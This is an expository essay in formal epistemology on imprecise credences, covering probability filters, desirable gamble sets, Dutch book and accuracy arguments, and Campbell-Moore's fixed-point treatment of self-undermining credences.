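A person's filter determines which gambles she finds desirable. A gamble is desirable if the filter contains the set of probability functions that give it a positive expected payoff. Suppose gambles f and g are both desirable. Because the filter is closed under intersections, it contains the set of functions that give both gambles a positive expected payoff. Each of those functions also gives f + g a positive expected payoff, so f + g is desirable because the filter is closed under supersets. Multiplying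 a gamble by a positive number does not change which functions give it a positive expected payoff, and no function gives a positive expected payoff to the gamble that always pays nothing.

The rule about gambles that cannot lose and might win requires the extra assumption that you believe every possible world has a positive probability. Campbell-Moore and Konek think the rule is too strong. The coin example counts against it, because if you believe that the probability of heads is either 0 or 1, you cannot consistently believe that heads and tails both have a positive probability.

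The *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning* accepted a longer version, *Probability Filters and Desirable Gambles* (2026), in February. In it, Campbell-Moore presents filters as a way to avoid some of the criticisms that led the statistician Peter Walley to give up credal sets for desirable gambles. One was that closed convex credal sets cannot distinguish strict from weak comparisons. The dart example shows how a filter can do this. You may think the dart is strictly more likely to hit the line than the single point at the centre of the board, but not by any positive amount. A filter can contain "the line is more likely than the centre" and, for every positive ε, "the difference is less than ε". No probability function satisfies all these contents, so allowing credal sets that are not closed would not be enough.

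Campbell-Moore suggests, in connection with sets of gambles, that a person may be unable to reason from infinitely many judgements at once. That would be a reason to require closure only for finitely many beliefs, but it is not very convincing for the dart, because it takes only a moment to see that no probability function satisfies all the beliefs. A better defence may be that each belief is reasonable and you have no reason based on the dart to give up one rather than another.

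### Filters of sets of gambles

Probability filters can capture a set of desirable gamble sets only if it obeys a mixing condition. Under this condition, if the mixtures of some gambles are sure to include a desirable one, the gambles themselves must too. Campbell-Moore (2024), in *Results about Sets of Desirable Gamble Sets*, drops this condition and works out what follows from given judgements.

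In the coin example, you judge that the pair of £1 and £10 gambles contains a desirable one. Suppose you now also judge it desirable to win £1 on heads and lose £1 on tails. If you combined ten of these even bets with the gamble that favours tails, you would break even on heads and lose £9 on tails, so that gamble and the even bet cannot both be desirable. The desirable gamble in the pair must therefore be the one that favours heads.

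In general, suppose you judge that each of finitely many sets contains a desirable gamble. There may be many ways to pick one gamble from each set, but only picks whose members could all be desirable matter. If each of those picks commits you to some member of a further set, then that set also contains a desirable gamble. Campbell-Moore proves that adding every set this rule yields gives the smallest coherent extension of your judgements. If the rule yields the empty set, no coherent extension exists.

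The judgement about the even bet must be about the right probability for heads, not just a hunch about which coin you have. Someone who is 60% sure that the coin has two heads has credence 0.6 in heads and should refuse both gambles in the pair. *The Logic Behind Desirable Sets of Things, and Its Filter Representation* (De Cooman, Van Camp and De Bock, 2023) accordingly describes Campbell-Moore's probability filters as a logic of statements about an "ideal unknown" probability measure.

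Her second main result uses filters that contain sets of coherent lists of desirable gambles, rather than sets of probability functions. A set of gambles counts as desirable if the filter contains the set of all lists that include at least one gamble from that set. Campbell-Moore proves that every such filter gives a coherent set of desirable gamble sets, and that every coherent set of desirable gamble sets arises from such a filter. She allows infinite sets of gambles but lets people draw conclusions from only finitely many judgements at a time. Jasper De Bock's stronger system lets them combine infinitely many, and in that system a single collection of lists is always enough.

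De Cooman and colleagues prove closely related results for "things" of any kind, including asserted propositions, provided there are rules for inferring that some things are desirable when others are. Campbell-Moore's representation is not one-to-one, because different filters can yield the same desirable gamble sets. De Cooman and colleagues make theirs one-to-one by using a narrower class of filters. Campbell-Moore wrote most of her paper in 2021, and both sides say they reached their results independently.

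### Why believe consistent contents?

These models describe imprecise beliefs but don't show that rational beliefs must be coherent. Moss holds that believing inconsistent contents is irrational, but she leaves open why. Campbell-Moore and Konek answer with a Dutch book argument, which shows that incoherent opinions commit a person to bets that together guarantee a loss.

Suppose a person believes both that rain is 80% likely and that no rain is 80% likely. Her first belief makes it desirable to take a bet that wins 90p if it rains and loses £1.10 if it doesn't, since the expected profit is 50p. Her second belief likewise makes it desirable to bet on no rain at the same stakes. If she takes both bets, she loses 20p whether or not it rains.

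The proof finds such bets geometrically. It starts from the probability function with the smallest total squared distance from the believed contents, which here gives rain 0.5. Moving from there to the first belief raises the probability of rain by 0.3 and lowers that of no rain by 0.3, which gives a bet that wins 30p if it rains and loses 30p if it doesn't. The second belief gives the opposite bet, so the two cancel. With a fee of 3p on each, both bets are still desirable, but together they lose money. Multiplying the stakes by 10/3 gives the bets of 90p and £1.10.

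The theorem assumes finitely many possible worlds and uses the closed convex hull of each content a person believes, which is the smallest closed convex set that contains it. She faces a sure loss if and only if some finite collection of these hulls has no member in common. If the hulls behind a finite collection of desirable gambles do share a member, then no gamble in the collection has a negative expected value under that probability function, so the gambles together cannot produce a sure loss.

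Some people with inconsistent beliefs are therefore not exposed to a sure loss. Suppose you believe that a train is more likely than not to be on time, and also that it is less likely than not. The closed convex hulls of the two contents share the value 0.5, so you avoid a sure loss, although you are committed to accepting bets that together are certain to pay nothing. Or suppose you believe that two coins are independent and also that they are not. The closed convex hull of each content is the set of all probability functions, so neither belief makes any interesting bet desirable. The dart thrower avoids a sure loss too, since any finite number of her beliefs are consistent. So the argument supports a weaker norm than Moss's, and one weaker even than the finite consistency that a probability filter requires, which the beliefs about the train and those about the coins also violate.

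Campbell-Moore and Konek write in a footnote that the accuracy-based approach is "ultimately the way that we should go", but leave it for future work. They think it would have to combine accuracy for imprecise probabilities with accuracy for plain beliefs, and both are difficult. If it rains, "it will rain" is true, but it is much less clear whether "rain is likelier than not" is true. Even for plain beliefs, Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson have argued that plausible norms support only something weaker than consistency. If one ticket in a large lottery must win, someone who believes of each ticket that it will lose has inconsistent beliefs, but nearly all of those beliefs are true.

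### Scoring gambles by two kinds of error

Campbell-Moore's publication list on PhilPeople includes no paper that scores imprecise states directly. The attempt closest to her models is Konek's (2023) *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, which scores sets of almost desirable gambles, meaning gambles that become desirable when we add any positive sum to them. Coherent sets of this kind are equivalent to closed convex credal sets.

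If it rains, the ideal set of desirable gambles contains exactly those that do not lose money. A person can make a mistake by including a gamble that loses money, and so wrongly judging it desirable, or by omitting one that does not. The penalty for each mistake grows with the amount lost or forgone. The inaccuracy of the whole set is the sum of the penalties over all gambles, weighted to keep the total finite.

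Konek proves that if a pound lost and a pound forgone have the same penalty, every probability function gives its own set of gambles a higher expected accuracy than any other set, ignoring differences too slight to affect the total. A person with a precise credence therefore has no reason to switch to an imprecise one. With a single proposition, Konek's result uses the same idea as the tickets in Schervish's theorem.

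Imprecise credences do better if losing a pound is worse than missing out on one. Konek's example has three possible worlds, but two are enough to see why. Suppose losing a pound counts twice as much as missing out on one, and the weighting treats rain and no rain alike. Among belief states that also treat the two alike, the most accurate is that of someone who accepts a gamble only if the possible gain is at least twice the possible loss. Someone whose probabilities for rain range from 1/3 to 2/3 behaves this way, and she is more accurate than someone with credence 0.5, whether or not it rains.

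Unfortunately, on the same measure, each precise credence strictly between 0 and 1 is dominated by a slightly wider interval. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem of Seidenfeld and colleagues, and Konek does not claim to escape it. He wants the weaker result that, for every coherent set, there is some reasonable measure on which nothing dominates that set and every incoherent set is dominated.

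For almost any closed convex credal set over three possible worlds that has some width in every direction, he constructs penalties on which nothing dominates the set. He calls the construction "lamentably baroque". His argument that the same penalties rule out all incoherent sets relies on two conjectures that he does not prove, one about scaling a gamble up or down and the other about mixing two gambles. He also leaves open how to extend the construction to more than three worlds and which penalties are reasonable in general. The last question seems to me the hardest for an accuracy argument, because a measure built to favour a particular credal set gives no independent reason to adopt that set.

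The dart example raises a problem for any such measure, although Campbell-Moore and Konek do not draw this consequence themselves. No probability function is compatible with the beliefs of the person in this example, so a score defined on the compatible functions, such as one that uses the nearest function or the midpoint of the set, cannot be applied. Konek's measure can be applied to her beliefs, but it cannot distinguish her from someone who gives the line probability 0, because both have the same almost desirable gambles even though they disagree about whether a free ticket on the line is desirable.

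One could reply that their opinions differ by less than any positive amount, so their accuracy should not differ either. That is reasonable if accuracy is continuous. But then accuracy gives no reason to leave the line open as a possibility rather than rule it out, and the richer model was needed to represent the opinion that leaves it open.

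## Indeterminate credences when every precise credence undermines itself

Let P be the proposition that your credence in P is below 0.5. Suppose your credence in P is 0.2. Then P is true, and you can tell that it is, so you should be certain of it. But if you were certain of P, P would be false, so your credence in it should be 0. Credence 0 would make P true again. You should revise any credence below 0.5 to 1, and any credence of 0.5 or more to 0.

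This is an undermining scenario, where adopting any precise credence gives you a reason to abandon it. Campbell-Moore (2021), in *Indeterminate Truth and Credences*, describes others that involve no self-reference. In one, if your credence that you'll remember your passport is at least 0.5, you will get on with other things and forget it. Otherwise you will worry about it and remember. In another, you are such a bad navigator that thinking your hotel is to the left is good evidence that it is to the right. You know exactly how the truth varies with your credence in these cases, so your evidence is neither thin nor conflicted. If these cases call for imprecise credences, the reason must differ from the one for a coin of unknown bias.

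### Caie's argument and the reply to it

Michael Caie argued in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) that in such cases accuracy favours credences that break the laws of probability. Suppose you have credence 0.5 in P and credence 1 in not-P. Your credence in P is not below 0.5, so P is false, and your Brier penalty is 0.25 + 0 = 0.25. If you obey the laws of probability, your credences are x and 1 − x. When x is at least 0.5, P is false and the penalty is 2x², which is at least 0.5. When x is below 0.5, P is true and the penalty is 2(1 − x)², which is more than 0.5.

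This is consistent with the dominance theorem, which compares belief states while holding the world fixed. Credences of 0.25 in P and 0.75 in not-P are more accurate than Caie's pair both if P is false (a penalty of 0.125 against 0.25) and if P is true (1.125 against 1.25). But adopting them would make P true and raise your penalty from 0.25 to 1.125. Caie therefore scores each belief state in the world that would be actual if you had it.

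Campbell-Moore's reply, *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence? A Reply to Caie*, appeared in the same journal, the *Philosophical Review*, in 2015. It considers what else Caie's criterion would imply. Unwelcome consequences are easy to construct. Take a proposition S that is true if either your credence in S is below 0.5 or your credence that 0 = 0 is at most 0.9. If you are certain that 0 = 0, S behaves just like P, and your lowest possible penalty is 0.25. If you lower your credence that 0 = 0 to 0.9, S is true whatever your credence in it, so you can be certain of S and your total penalty is 0.01. Caie's criterion would then require you to doubt that 0 = 0, even though you have no new evidence against it.

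One could accept this as a consequence of treating accuracy as a goal to promote. In the 2021 chapter, Campbell-Moore calls Caie's approach consequentialist and sets it aside. She follows Joyce, and Konek and Levinstein, who ask what you should think given the evidence that you have a certain credence. On their approach, Caie's pair undermines itself too. Once you know that your credence in P is 0.5, you know that P is false and should lower your credence to 0.

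### From truth to credence

Campbell-Moore's own proposal goes back at least to *Imprecise probabilities and undermining scenarios*, a 2018 talk at the London School of Economics in which she suggested that someone who cannot reach a stable opinion should adopt imprecise probabilities. The 2021 chapter develops the idea by comparing P with the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". If the liar sentence is true, it is not true, and if it is not true, it is true.

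One response to the liar paradox uses supervaluation, a technique that philosophers also apply to vague words. No exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, but we could draw a line in many acceptable places, and each way of drawing it is a precisification. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every precisification, definitely untrue if it is true on none, and indefinite otherwise. If a man is borderline bald, "He is bald or he isn't" is definitely true, although neither "He is bald" nor "He isn't bald" is.

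The other ingredient is a fixed point, which is anything that a procedure leaves unchanged. If the procedure is to subtract a number from 1, the only fixed point is 0.5. Saul Kripke used fixed points in a theory of truth, and the version that Campbell-Moore adapts starts with two lists, one of sentences that are definitely true and one of sentences that are definitely untrue. We consider every precise way of dividing sentences into true and untrue that agrees with both lists. For each division, we work out which sentences would be true if it were correct. Sentences that come out true every time form the new first list, and those that never do form the new second list. Some pairs of lists are fixed points of this procedure, and in these pairs the liar sentence is on neither list. It comes out untrue under divisions that count it true, and true under divisions that count it untrue, so the results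 always disagree about it.

To apply this to belief, Campbell-Moore takes the precisifications to be precise credence functions. An indeterminate credence is then a set of these functions, and no fact settles which one the person has. She assumes that each case has a revision function, ρ, where ρ(c) is the credence function that someone with c should move to on reflection. Revising each member of a set C gives the revised set, R(C).

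For the proposition P, ρ(0) = 1 and ρ(1) = 0. So if C is the set {0, 1}, R(C) is {1, 0}, which is the same set. C is therefore stable even though each of its members undermines itself. It is the only stable set, because every revision leads to 0 or 1 and neither number is stable without the other. The interval from 0 to 1 is unstable because no credence is revised to 0.3. Any model that fills in the gaps between a set's members would therefore rule out this solution.

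When we include not-P, the two members are the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0), and both obey the laws of probability. This is an advantage over Caie's proposal, because Campbell-Moore does not have to choose between a stable opinion and a coherent one.

The indeterminacy can be slight. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that your golf shot depends on your confidence in the way the passport does, and that otherwise you have a 50% chance of a hole-in-one. If your credence in success is at least 0.5, you should revise it to 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. If it is lower, you should revise it to 0.495 + 0.01 = 0.505. The only stable state is the set of those two numbers. Your credence is then definitely above 0.3, for example, which could matter to your decisions. A model that recorded only which propositions have a definite credence would omit this fact.

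### The stability condition

Revising the members of a set does not always lead to a fixed point. Suppose you know that any credence above 0 you have in a claim is too high, but that credence 0 would also be wrong. In Campbell-Moore's precise version, credence 0 calls for a revision to 1, and any other credence x for a revision to x/2. Whatever set you start with, after n revisions every member is above 0 and no greater than 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. A set that revision left unchanged could contain only numbers that are above 0 and within all these bounds, and no such number exists. The dart that might hit a line raised the same difficulty.

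Her solution is to allow limits. The closure of a set contains its members and everything that sequences of its members converge to. An indeterminate credence C is non-undermining, on her definition, if and only if

R(C) ⊆ C ⊆ closure(R(C)).

The first half requires the set to contain the revision of each of its members. The second half requires every member to be either the revision of some member or a limit of such revisions. In the overconfidence case, only the set {0, 1, 1/2, 1/4, ...} meets both requirements. Revising its members gives {1, 1/2, 1/4, ...}, and 0 is the limit of that sequence.

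Campbell-Moore proves that every revision function has at least one non-empty set that meets this condition. She starts with the set of all credence functions, revises every member, adds the limits, and repeats, if necessary beyond any finite number of steps. Each set lies inside the one before, and because the space of credence functions is compact, shrinking non-empty closed sets always have a member in common. The process therefore cannot end with the empty set. In her 2016 doctoral thesis, she had said that revising the members, without adding the limits, would guarantee a fixed point. The 2021 chapter corrects this, because the only fixed point may then be the empty set.

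It is harder to see why 0 should count as a candidate in the overconfidence case. You know that credence 0 would be wrong, and no other member of the set supports adopting it. Campbell-Moore's precedent is the theory of truth, where using lists of definite verdicts brings back divisions that no revision produces, and there would be no fixed points without them. But the precedent only shows that such additions are useful. She says that she would like to require a fixed point of plain revision wherever one exists, and that her condition does not do so.

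A probability filter could avoid the awkward limit of 0. If the filter contains "above 0" and "at most 1/2ⁿ" for every n, it rules out 0 and stays the same when we halve all the credences. Campbell-Moore suggests in a note that her work with Konek may make fixed points easier to secure.

Another difficulty is that ρ applies only to precise credences, so the condition does not cover cases where a proposition's truth depends on whether your credence is definite. Let P* be true exactly when your credence in P* is not definitely at least 0.5. If your credence is indeterminate between 0 and 1, P* is true, and you should be certain of it. But then your credence is definitely at least 0.5, and P* is false. Theories of the liar paradox face a similar problem, which logicians call revenge.

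### Determinate recommendations

Campbell-Moore returned to these cases in *Epistemic Dilemmas, Undermining Scenarios and Determinate Recommendations*, which the University of Bristol dates to April 2026. Nick Hughes summarises the paper in *Epistemic Dilemmas*, his guide to the volume that includes it. According to Hughes, she shows that different solutions to the liar paradox lead to different advice about undermining scenarios. She focuses on the supervaluational solution and concludes that we should represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions because a single function is too restrictive.

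In the 2021 model, a set's "determinate recommendations" are whatever the revisions of all its members have in common. The members of {0, 1} recommend different credences in P, so the set does not determinately recommend either one. But both recommend a credence that is 0 or 1, so the set determinately recommends that, and both its members satisfy it. More generally, the second half of the stability condition requires a stable set to have every property that all the revisions share, as long as the property carries over to limits.

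The basic advice has not changed since 2018. The later chapter adds a comparison with the other theories of truth and, according to Hughes, suggests that her answer is close to saying that one should always suspend judgement in these cases. That is an odd description of {0, 1}, because we usually think that someone who suspends judgement is certain neither way, whereas here you are certain one way or the other on every precisification.

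Others have used indeterminacy differently. Hughes notes that Caie himself argued in 2012, about belief rather than credence, that it is indeterminate which attitude a person in such a case has. Nick Leonard finds problems with this view and holds that it is indeterminate which attitude she should have. Graham Priest thinks she faces a real dilemma and will be irrational whatever she believes.

### Scoring the candidates

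The same reading of credal sets offers a way to avoid the impossibility results. Levinstein (2019), in *Imprecise Epistemic Values and Imprecise Credences*, claims that the arguments against imprecise credences fail if we understand imprecise credences as indeterminate. Those arguments assign a penalty to the set and compare that penalty with those of precise credences. If your credence is indeterminate, the set only lists the candidate precise credences, each of which already has an ordinary penalty.

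Suppose your credence in rain is indeterminate between all the values from 0.3 to 0.6. Your Brier penalty is then indeterminate between 0.16 and 0.49 if it rains, and between 0.09 and 0.36 if it stays dry. Each candidate credence has penalties that lie on the curve for precise credences, so your credence is definitely undominated. Whichever candidate is yours, you expect it to be more accurate than any other. Schoenfield allows for indeterminacy and need not disagree with this.

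Defenders of the standard view wanted a credal set to be a belief state in its own right, one that might justify preferences like those about Ellsberg's urn. They lose this if credences are indeterminate, because you have a single probability function on every precisification. Those preferences are then definitely irrational if expected winnings are what matters.

Levinstein's second argument tries to explain why someone would have indeterminate credences, which removing an objection to them does not do. He follows William James, who distinguished the aim of believing truths from the aim of avoiding errors. Levinstein holds that a rational person can value truth in many different ways and need not have settled on one precise way. If her values are unsettled, her beliefs may be too.

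Values could have this effect when you are choosing your initial credences, because the choice can depend on how you measure inaccuracy. Once you have probabilistic credences, every strictly proper measure favours keeping them, so a change of measure gives you no reason to change your mind. Suppose someone choosing her initial credence wants to minimise her worst possible penalty, and her measure gives weight 2t to Schervish's tickets at price t. A credence of x then has a penalty of 2x³/3 if the proposition is false and 1/3 − x² + 2x³/3 if it is true. The worst case is least bad when the two are equal, which happens when x² = 1/3, so she should start with a credence of about 0.58. If the weight is 2(1 − t) instead, she should start with about 0.42. Someone who has not settled between the two measures may have no settled credence either.

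### Stability and accuracy

Levinstein's way of scoring has an awkward result for Campbell-Moore's central example. If your credence in P is 0, P is true, so you have credence 0 in a truth and credence 1 in a falsehood, and your penalty is 2, the highest possible. If your credence in P is 1, P is false, and your penalty is again 2. The only stable state is therefore one in which your credences are definitely as inaccurate as possible, whereas someone with credence 0.5 in both P and not-P has a penalty of only 0.5.

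Stability has some connection with accuracy. Campbell-Moore suggests that ρ(c) could be the result of updating c on the fact that c is your credence function. Joyce takes it to be the credence function you would expect to be most accurate, given that you have c. Campbell-Moore notes that the two will typically be the same. So a stable precise credence is one that you expect to be most accurate once you know that you have it. But a set can be stable without containing any such credence, because its stability depends only on how its members are related to one another.

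An example from Hilary Greaves shows that stability does not ensure accuracy, even when a precise credence is stable. Alice's boss dislikes confidence, so if she has credence x that she will be promoted, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. Credence 0.5 is stable, with an expected penalty of 0.25 for that proposition. Campbell-Moore's condition also accepts the set {0.2, 0.8}, because each member is the chance of promotion if Alice's credence is the other. The condition gives her no reason to prefer 0.5, although the expected penalty for either member of the set is 0.52.

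A consequentialist like Caie will reject the condition because of these numbers. Campbell-Moore can reply that someone with credence 0.5 in P knows that P is false and so cannot rely on her own opinion. That is a good reason not to settle on 0.5, but it appeals to her evidence about herself, and the total accuracy of her beliefs counts against it.

### Back to thin evidence

Undermining scenarios are unusual. Your credence in rain tomorrow is normally no evidence about the weather, and Campbell-Moore represents this by setting ρ(c) = c. Every precise credence and every set of credences is then stable. She wants this result, and formulates her condition to allow even the set of all values strictly between 0.2 and 0.8. But stability therefore gives no reason to respond to a coin of unknown bias with an interval rather than with 0.5.

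It also doesn't distinguish that coin from one you know to be fair, unless the revision function includes further rules. Campbell-Moore mentions the Principal Principle as a rule we might add. The function would then revise every credence about the fair coin to 0.5, so only 0.5 would be stable. For the other coin, precise and imprecise credences would remain equally acceptable.

Levinstein's argument from values has a better chance of applying when evidence is thin. If you know that a coin is fair, your credence should be 0.5 however you value truth, but if you don't know its bias, your values can make a difference. But the amount of indeterminacy depends on how unsettled those values are, and it need not match the range of chances that the evidence leaves open. In the example above, the credences ranged only from about 0.42 to 0.58, while Joyce would want every value from 0.05 to 0.95 for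 Schoenfield's coin. Levinstein also argues only that unsettled values are permissible. Someone who settles on the Brier score and minimises her worst penalty will have a credence of exactly 0.5, and his argument gives her no reason to think she has made a mistake.
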